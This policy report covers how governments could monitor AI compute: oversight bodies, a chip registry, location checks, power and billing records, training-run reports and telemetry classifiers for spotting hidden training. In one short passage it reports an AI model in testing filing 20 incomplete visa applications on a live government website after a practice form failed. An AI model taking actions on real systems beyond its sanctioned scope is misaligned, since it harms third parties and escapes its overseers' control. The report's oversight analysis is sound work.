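An export-control agency can act immediately because it already has legal powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Eastland and Cook reported that both companies considered the government's actions excessive for the safety problems it had identified. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary rule. Export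 law also gives officials little power over a domestic developer that trains on domestic chips and keeps the model to itself.

A technical institute, by contrast, may have staff who understand a training run very well but have no right to see it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that companies currently give outside testers access to models at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and one release at a time.

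An intelligence office can protect secrets better than either, which matters because a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies. But the Council's article warns against letting an oversight body turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies, and many countries restrict what their intelligence services may collect at home, where most of the sites covered by a compute plan would be.

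Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing, competition and data protection together. They argue that the federal government keeps applying laws written for other industries, and that each improvised fix makes the next one harder. Legislators could give a new agency all the powers a compute plan needs, but they would first have to agree on them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In the United States, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a federal AI law, or on whether it should override state laws.

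### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency council named using his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The Hindustan Times lists the vice president and the defence secretary among the members. Its outside advisers are the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who was previously Trump's AI adviser.

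The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). This started a 120-day period, so its report to Trump should be due around 12 February 2027 (or 1 February, if counted from the announcement). The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The group also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

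Some of the task force's work already has named leaders. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

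The White House has released few details about the Super Intelligence Force's resources. Press accounts of its charter mention no budget and no power to direct other agencies. They describe its tasks as studying, coordinating and making recommendations on models, incidents and threats to infrastructure, and do not mention counting chips or listing data centres. The Force is therefore not yet a lead body for compute. It could lead to one, because Wiles may extend its term or move its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian summary of POLITICO's reporting on the charter.

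Kupor has defended the group against the charge that it will simply trust the industry. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and enforce it. Critics doubt that a temporary group can do this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the group lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Trahan's point matters more for a plan that must last for years, since a president can dissolve the group as quickly as he created it.

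The Justice Department set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Two senior officials under the Attorney General lead it, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities, drafts guidance for prosecutors and serves as the department's contact with Clayton's group. This work is useful, but prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law, and keeping a training run secret does not violate any federal reporting duty.

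### The White House accord and the proposed watchdog

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that they promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, form teams to run these controls, work with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

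On 3 December officials and the six companies added dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will introduce the controls
- by 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for the controls
- also by 31 January, an independent committee of its board aims to meet to review compliance

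An auditor can check whether these things happened, which makes the accord more specific than most voluntary pledges. But the companies hire the auditors, write the standards and review their own compliance. The accord is also a poor basis for compute monitoring because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, have not signed it.

A more formal version of self-regulation would follow the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in July 2026. Companies would submit models for up to 30 days of tests before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Days later, Eastland and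 Cook reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for an AI regulator under the SEC. It was still unclear how the regulator would be funded and what it would test.

The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal. Its main attraction is that industry money could pay for scarce experts and expensive testing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Others think the body Hassabis proposed would be too weak. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), former Treasury official Steele accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but not as a replacement for public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that the SEC must approve its work. Without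 a similar law, an AI body would have only the rules its members accepted.

That objection is convincing, especially for compute. A member-funded body could develop good tests for models, but the firms paying for it would include the largest owners and users of the chips it had to count. The accord's December milestones do not create such a body. But Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC, and in October the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicted that he would probably give the six companies implicit approval to start one.

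### The EU and UK arrangements

The EU chose a regulator inside its existing executive. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts that work to its AI Office. The office therefore doesn't have to negotiate access to models, but it has less power over data centres, which report under a different law. The Act also excludes national security, which remains with the member states, so the office would score less well on access to secrets than on authority.

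The UK began by building technical expertise. It announced an expert taskforce in April 2023 and that November turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry. Setting up the institute was far quicker than writing a law, but developers still choose whether to let it test their models.

Both cases suggest that a government can't get authority, skill and speed all from one new body. The invented country could begin with a council, which needs only a decision by the head of government and can start the list of large sites within weeks. The decision should include an end date, by which parliament would need to have created a small permanent compute office, with a technical institute to advise it and a regulator to enforce the rules. Without one, the council may continue without powers of its own.

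### Powers over programmes that others run

A compute office would depend on customs, energy and security agencies that answer to their own ministers, much as the US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) depended on departments it could not direct. It would need three powers.

The first is a say in other agencies' budgets. Under US law, the White House drug policy office reviews other agencies' drug-control budgets and certifies whether they are adequate. In the invented country, the compute office could likewise certify each agency's spending on the plan before the finance ministry accepted it. If the energy regulator wanted to cut the staff who compare data centres' power use with their declared chips, the compute office could object before the cut took effect. Certification leaves the money with the agency that does the work, so ministers are more likely to accept it than a transfer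 of funds.

The law should also require agencies to report to the lead body. It should name an official in each agency, the records that official must send and when they are due. A general duty to cooperate is much weaker because an agency can satisfy it by attending meetings.

Finally, the compute office needs a way to settle disputes. For example, if customs refused to share chip serial numbers because importers supplied them in confidence, it and the compute office could have five working days to agree. After that, the compute office would decide, and the customs minister would have another five days to appeal to the head of government. These deadlines would keep the dispute from lasting months, though data law may still limit what customs can share.

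A compute plan should specify whether a body that receives notice of an action can also stop it. The Justice Department's memorandum leaves this unclear. Under it, the department's offices should, at the task force's request, give notice when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. According to National Law Review, the memorandum does not appear to require approval, but the extra step tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another place to intervene. The Super Intelligence Force can take disputes to the president's chief of staff, which may resolve them quickly, but only while the White House is interested.

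### What companies, auditors and regional governments should do

Developers know the most about planned training runs, so they should give notice of them, report incidents and explain unusual use of compute. An expert panel advising California's governor recommended in November 2026 that developers also disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This would help fill the gap in what governments know about internal use. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

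Cloud providers should name their large customers and report sudden increases in use. They can see how many chips a customer rents even when they can't see the work itself. Chipmakers should keep sales and serial-number records and support location checks. Neither should make the final decision about its own customers, because a provider that reports a customer too readily may lose the business to a less careful rival. Giving every provider the same reporting duty removes most of that disadvantage.

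Outside auditors can count chips, compare records and test whether a developer's reports are accurate. But they usually depend on the developer for access and fees. A staff member at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The California panel would license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider having state officials assign them to companies.

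Regional governments issue many of the permits for data centres, so they often learn of a site before any chips arrive. They should pass permit records to the lead body. In the United States, states have also been quicker than Congress to impose duties on developers. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The California panel would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

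The federal government has partly treated this state activity as a problem. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. A newer task force in the department is to incorporate that work. Companies reasonably object to meeting different deadlines in each state, but a national rule that overrode state reporting without replacing it would leave officials with less information. The simplest compromise is for companies to file one national report, which the lead body shares with the states that need it.

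### Relying on the industry without serving it

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies to explain the technology and gradually adopt their view of what is practical. The risk is high for compute because companies hold the data and most of the expertise.

In May 2026 a draft US order would have given the government 90 days to review frontier models. After objections from the industry, including from Sacks, Trump signed an order with a 30-day period, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. This is evidence of influence but doesn't prove capture, because companies may have been right that 90 days was too long. An outsider can't tell without seeing the reasons for the change. Ramzanali and Lenhart give another example, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic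 that would have let companies pay the evaluators checking their models and would have overridden several kinds of state law. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because officials who don't understand data centres will write rules that are easy to evade or impossible to follow. The Council on Foreign Relations' July article suggests a better approach, in which companies could pay for shared testing equipment but only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. It compares evaluators paid directly by companies to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers they rated.

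Engineers from cloud providers can advise a compute office on how to measure use, while officials set the threshold and publish their reasons. The office should also publish companies' proposals and record which ones it accepted, so that an auditor can investigate if nearly every change to a draft favours the largest firms.

### Example: an unreported training run

Suppose a developer in the invented country begins a 10^26 FLOP training run without giving the notice that the plan requires. The run would take 19 days at one of the three largest sites, so it could begin and end between two monthly customer lists and appear on neither. The plan therefore also needs to make operators report when a customer's use rises sharply.

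In the table, the compute office is the lead body, and day 0 is the start of the run. Only one body is responsible for each step, though others may help. The office opens a case if a customer has more than 30,000 chips in total and the office cannot find a notice.

| Step | Accountable body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report any customer that starts using more than 5,000 chips | Site operator | Day 2 |
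| Add up the customer's chips at all sites and look for a notice | Compute office | Day 3 |
| Explain the job and estimate its total FLOP | Developer | Day 6 |
| Check the explanation against records of what ran on the chips | Technical institute | Day 9 |
| Find out who controls the customer | Security service | Day 9 |
| Decide whether the plan required a notice | Compute office | Day 10 |
| Order the missing notice or suspend the run | AI regulator | Day 12 |
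| Confirm at the site that the developer complied | Industry ministry's inspectors | Day 14 |
| Tell the head of government which step failed, if any | Compute office | 30 days after the case closes |

Even with these demanding deadlines, a run at one of the largest sites would be nearly three quarters complete by day 14, and a run at one of the seven sites with 40,000 chips would be about a fifth complete. The regulator could suspend suspicious runs on day 3 instead, but wrongly idling 150,000 chips until day 10 would cost about $50 million, or $7.2 million a day, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A reasonable compromise is to allow an early suspension only if the developer refuses to answer or the customer's identity is false.

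The process depends on the operator's first report, which is a problem when the operator is also the developer. Two other bodies should be required to look for missed cases. The electricity regulator could compare each site's power use with its declared customers every month, although heavy inference might look much like training. The labour ministry could run a confidential channel for employees. The California panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be freer than current staff to report a hidden run. Either route might reveal a 19-day run only after it had ended, but officials could still examine the model and penalise the operator.

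In the United States, no federal body would be accountable for most of these steps in December 2026. Michael's system is meant to receive reports of incidents, which would not include a large training run where nothing goes wrong.

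## Collecting data on chips, sites and workloads, and checking it

The compute office in the last example could miss a training run if the site operator did not report it, so a compute plan needs at least two sources of data on the same chips. The main possible sources are a compute registry, location checks, satellite images, permits, power records, identity checks on cloud customers, reports of training runs, and workload data (records of what jobs ran on which chips, for how long and for what purpose).

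### A compute registry

Operators declare every chip to a compute registry, giving its model, serial number, owner, site and installation date, and update the entry after a delivery, sale or retirement. Importers and sellers report the same serial numbers from their own invoices. The office can then compare two companies' records of the same delivery, and inspectors can count the chips on site.

None of this needs new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the sites. Inspectors would count the chips and could install cameras to check that none leave. The paper is mainly about treaties between rival states, but Scher and Thiergart expect many of the same methods to work for domestic regulation. They would rather track chips than search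 for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. The supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in frontier AI chips.

A registry includes only the chips that owners declare. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of these are attributed to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. A legal duty to declare would bring most of the smaller firms into the registry, but not owners who are hiding.

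The EU's energy reporting for data centres is the nearest existing test of such a duty. Before copying the scheme, drafters should ask the European Commission what share of the covered sites filed in the first round, due in September 2024, and why the others did not. They should also ask what share of computing capacity the filing sites held, because a count of sites can mislead. If 15 of the invented country's small sites failed to declare, its registry would cover only 75 per cent of the sites but more than 96 per cent of the chips, whereas losing one of the three largest sites would leave it with 98 per cent of the sites and only 85 per cent of the chips.

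### Balancing the chip accounts

Once a registry has run for a year, the office can check it as an accountant checks a warehouse. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus retirements and exports, should equal the number of chips that operators declare at the end of the year. Suppose the invented country's records look like this:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Declared at the start of the year | 800,000 |
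| Delivered, from customs and sellers' records | + 260,000 |
| Retired | − 40,000 |
| Exported | − 10,000 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 1,010,000 |
| Declared at the end of the year | 1,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 10,000 |

If all 10,000 missing chips were H100s in one working cluster, they could perform about 3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. That is about three times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk and about a third of the American and Californian thresholds.

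The gap may have an innocent cause. Some chips may be in crates at a warehouse, or an operator may have scrapped broken ones without reporting it. An error of 1.25 per cent in the opening count would produce the whole gap. The first year's balance is therefore mainly a test of the records, and it becomes more useful once inspectors have checked the opening count.

The records could balance to zero and still be wrong, since 10,000 smuggled chips could cancel out 10,000 undeclared imports. Matching individual chips by serial number solves this problem. If any are missing, the office would usually start with the company that last signed for them.

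### Choosing sites for inspection

Inspectors cannot count a million chips every year, so they need a sample. Suppose 3 of the 60 sites have made false declarations. If inspectors choose n sites at random, the chance that they visit none of the three is:

(60 − n)(59 − n)(58 − n) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58)

With 12 inspections, the inspectors have a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one false declaration. They would need 32 inspections for a 90 per cent chance. Both results hold only if a visit always reveals a false declaration and the operator cannot correct it beforehand. If inspectors caught only 80 per cent of the false declarations at the sites they visited, their chance with 12 inspections would fall to 41 per cent.

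| Inspection programme | Chance of finding at least one of the three sites |
|---|---|
| 12 random sites | 49% |
| 32 random sites | 90% |
| 12 random sites a year for three years | 87% |
| The ten largest sites and 2 random others | 12%, if all three are outside the ten largest |
| The ten largest sites and 22 random others | 83%, if all three are outside the ten largest |

The three-year programme assumes that inspectors draw a new sample of sites each year and that the same three sites keep making false declarations. It suits a country with few inspectors, but it could take years to find an urgent problem. An office that mainly wants to know who can train frontier models should visit the ten largest sites every year, because they hold 73 per cent of the chips. It would still need to visit a random sample of the other sites, or their operators would soon learn that they won't be inspected.

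### Location verification

Between inspections, a government can check remotely whether chips have moved. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of tracking chips on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It judged pings more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. It also expects pings to cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows.

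In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with an authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed and network equipment adds delay. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

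A fast reply to a ping can rule out that a chip is on another continent, but it cannot show which of two neighbouring data centres holds it. A slow reply is ambiguous, since the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. Sending pings from servers close to the data centres reduces both problems. Someone must also know where each chip should be, which is one reason why *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining pings with a central registry.

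IAPS estimated that a purely software-based location verification system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The estimates may be compatible, because the system CSET prefers also needs inspectors to follow up suspicious results. A budget should treat $1 million as the cost of the software alone and add the cost of inspectors.

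CSET would let companies choose their method at first, so that industry could test several before BIS required any particular one. The Chip Security Act would allow a similar range of methods. CSET also wants one body to track every chip's intended location, even after several sales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Overall, it expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

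### How many alerts would be real?

Location checks would raise false alarms, as radiation monitors did at US borders. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the invented country's million chips, and that a location check flags 95 per cent of the diverted chips (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The calculation also assumes that each alert is independent.

| Chips | Number | Alerts |
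|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 1,000 | 950 |
| In the right place | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only about 9 per cent of the alerts are real. If a second check of the flagged chips had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first, about 1,000 alerts would remain, and 90 per cent of them would be real. Repeating the ping over the same congested network would not achieve this, because the congestion could cause the same mistake again. The office could instead ask the operator for a photograph of the serial number or send a ping from another server. False alarms would also tend to come in groups. One faulty network connection could flag all 2,300 chips at a small site, and one phone call might clear them.

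The share of real alerts depends heavily on how common diversion is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations alone that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is about 3 per cent of all the compute that chip designers had sold by then. If 3 per cent of the invented country's chips had been diverted, three quarters of the alerts would be real at the same error rates. Location checks therefore make most sense for chips on routes that smugglers are known to use.

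### Satellite, permit and power records

Officials can look for data centres without their owners' help, using the same public records and satellite images as Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips sold, while Epoch AI itself estimates that they held 26 per cent of computing capacity. By either figure, a government relying only on these sources would miss most of the hardware, although Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

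Public estimates are also less precise than the invented country needs. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so its estimate for a site that draws 56 megawatts could be anywhere from 40 to 78 megawatts, equivalent to 29,000 to 56,000 H100s. The plan's objective allows an error of only 25 per cent. Satellite images can show that a site exists and roughly how large it is, but officials need declarations or meter readings for the rest.

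Governments can check declared chip counts against readings from electricity meters, which are already in place. If an operator declares 40,000 H100s and its site draws 70 megawatts instead of the expected 56, the difference would be enough to run another 10,000 chips. It could also come from inefficient cooling or ordinary servers, so the reading is a reason to ask the operator for an explanation. A site that draws only 28 megawatts may have idle chips, or may not have all the chips it declared.

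Power data reveal little about what the chips are doing. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection, but notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling without other data. No published study has measured how often it would raise a false alarm. Small training runs are even harder to detect. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A 10^26 FLOP run over 90 days would draw about 300 times as much.

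### Identity checks and chip-hours

A plan needs cloud providers to check their large customers as banks check account holders, because meters cannot show who is renting the chips. According to Ansari, such a check would establish who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the compute for. He considers this achievable in the near term. One provider can do it fairly easily, but coordinating several is harder, and even an honest developer may rent from three or four.

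Providers' billing systems already record the type of chip each customer uses, the hours of use and often the networking and power draw. Ansari rates these records as usable now. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider would not have to look at the customer's code or data.

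Under the report's assumptions about H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A customer with 20,000 chips would use half of those chip-hours in 72 days without reaching the 30,000 chips at which the compute office opens a case. A warning at 50 per cent of the compute threshold would therefore catch a slow run that a limit on chips alone would miss.

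Many of these warnings would concern companies that use their chips to answer customers' questions. The office could clear a known service quickly by asking what it sells and comparing the answer with the service's past chip use. The office should add up chip-hours across providers itself, since no provider can see a customer's use elsewhere. Identity checks don't cover a developer that owns its data centre, so the office has to get those figures from the developer.

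### Reports of training runs

A useful report has two parts. Before the run, the developer gives its start date, sites, number of chips and expected FLOP. Afterwards, the developer reports the actual FLOP and explains any large difference. In 2024, BIS proposed compulsory reports on frontier models and computing clusters. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that they would also have covered cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ansari thinks the since-revoked 2023 order behind the proposal showed that such reporting is administratively workable, but that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be when a developer has reason to mislead.

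Even honest developers can arrive at different compute totals, because one might count only the final training run while another adds failed attempts, fine-tuning and the compute used to produce artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for a common standard. The principles are meant to leave less room for gaming, work the same way across companies and countries, and avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks. For example, if safety work counted towards a threshold, a developer just below it would have a reason to do less of it. A plan should settle these definitions before the first report is due so that officials can compare reports.

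Billing records give only a rough check on total compute. Suppose a developer reports 8×10^25 FLOP, and the provider confirms that the developer used 40,000 H100s for 72 days. If the chips ran at 32 per cent of their top speed, the report is correct and the model is below the 10^26 threshold. At 40 per cent, the developer should have reported about 10^26.

Details of the model allow a second calculation. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes:

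FLOP of the run ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those. If the two methods disagree by more than about a fifth, the auditor should ask the developer for the logs of the run.

### Accounting for all of a developer's compute

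A report on one training run leaves out everything else a developer does with its chips, including the experiments that take up much of its research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for all its compute. The paper, published in November, proposes slowing research on more capable AI by moving compute to other work, such as serving customers. In its example, research that improves capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. The accounting would be useful to a government even without such a limit, and it has four steps.

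1. **Log the work.** The company records every job, its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. Research jobs also have an owner and links to their code and data sets. For inference, the log records the model, the account and the amount of text processed, and whether the results feed into later training.
2. **Convert and classify.** The company converts all its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems then sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates its idle compute, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that nobody has used yet.
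3. **Disclose the results.** Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes the share of compute in each category, its method, its conversion rates and an estimate of its error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
4. **Audit them.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random projects test the classification with little effort. If 10 per cent of the compute the company put in that category did not belong there, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a misclassified project, which may be difficult, as Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work.

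The proposers do not consider this basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what officials want to detect. If the 6 per cent refers to a company's total compute, the method could easily detect a fall in the share used for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. But for a developer with 500,000 H100s, 6 per cent is 30,000 chips, nearly enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. The method therefore cannot rule out a single unreported run.

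The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also proposes rules on how US developers allocate compute. It considers the alternative of regulating companies according to how risky their work is, which the paper says would be ideal if run well, but less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessments are subjective. IFP's conditional form of pacing would need similar accounts.

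### Disclosing how much research AI does

Compute accounts could miss AI systems taking over much of a company's research work from its staff, because the research might still use the same number of chips as last year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier developers, addresses this with a different kind of report in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

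ARI's August blueprint would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and how people oversee it, and to report any material change within four business days. The requirement would apply to a company that has started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule. ARI's wider rules also cover models that a company uses only internally.

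Under ARI's framework, the government could order an examination if a report looked wrong, and would publish combined figures once a year. Government examiners would do the checking at first, because ARI sees no healthy market for independent auditors yet. Even if one develops, the government would keep doing some examinations so that it could judge the auditors' work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the framework in October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, as the Super Intelligence Force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

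Some companies already publish similar figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. OpenAI also argues that developers should be required to publish such indicators.

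Each company chose what to measure and took its own measurements, so officials cannot yet compare these figures reliably. The figures suggest that quarterly reports may be too infrequent. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. If that growth continued, use would more than quadruple between two quarterly reports. ARI's four-day rule would help only if the regulator set a numerical threshold for a material change.

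### Reading workloads from the chips

Developers write their own workload logs, so an auditor needs other evidence to check them against. Training and inference leave different patterns in a chip's power draw, memory use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a classifier can recognise training from nine such readings, which Nvidia chips can provide every second. The readings contain no code, training data or model weights.

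The two researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They classified the runs with a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees. In their baseline test, it correctly classified 98.2 per cent of the runs not used to build it. It identified 98.9 per cent of training runs and misclassified 3.06 per cent of the others as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as 30.

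When the classifier reported training, it was right 97.4 per cent of the time. This figure would be lower at most inference sites, because training made up 62 per cent of the whole data set and would be a smaller share of the work there. If only one job in 100 were training and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the alerts would be right. The operator can adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more training runs.

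Classifiers can also be less accurate on chips they weren't trained on. One trained on one type of data-centre chip was more than 90 per cent accurate on other types, but classifiers trained on consumer cards were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A compute office would therefore need examples from each new generation of chips. The experiments also used at most eight chips at once and about 117 chip-hours in total, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks. The results depend on the readings being genuine, and they show whether a chip is being used for training but not how large the whole run is.

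The method places little burden on the operator because it does not measurably slow the chips. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari report that a detailed profiling tool added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to running time. Collecting every reading centrally would still be excessive, since a million chips would produce nine million readings a second. Operators could run the classifier themselves and send only the results, and auditors could check a sample.

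Chips that count their own operations would provide more direct evidence, but they are much further from use. Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips, so a plan that starts now can't depend on it.

Logs and chip data are most useful when auditors combine them with the registry. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator records what each chip did, a verifier checks some of the records, perhaps by rerunning part of a job, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose the operator of a site with 40,000 H100s accounts for 95 per cent of its chip-hours in a month. The remaining 1.4 million would allow only 2×10^24 FLOP. But if 5 per cent were unexplained at all 60 sites, the national total would reach 10^26 FLOP in about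 two months. The office should therefore limit unexplained chip-hours across the whole country as well as at each site.

### The order in which to build the sources

The invented country's main objective is to know who can train frontier models, so it should start with records its agencies already have and add new techniques once it has data to check their results against. The dates below are working assumptions.

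| When | What to build | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | A list of sites from permits, grid connections, customs data and satellite images | Needs little new law, and shows which operators should register |
| Months 3 to 9 | The registry, with inspections of the ten largest sites | Gives an opening count for the chip accounts |
| Months 6 to 12 | Customer lists, chip-hour totals and notices of training runs | Links the chips to the developers that use them |
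| Months 9 to 18 | Audited compute accounts and reports on automated research from frontier developers | Needs agreed definitions and trained auditors |
| From month 12 | Trials of ping checks and chip readings at five sites | Inspectors can use the registry to measure the error rates |
| Later | Metering built into chips | Needs years of development |

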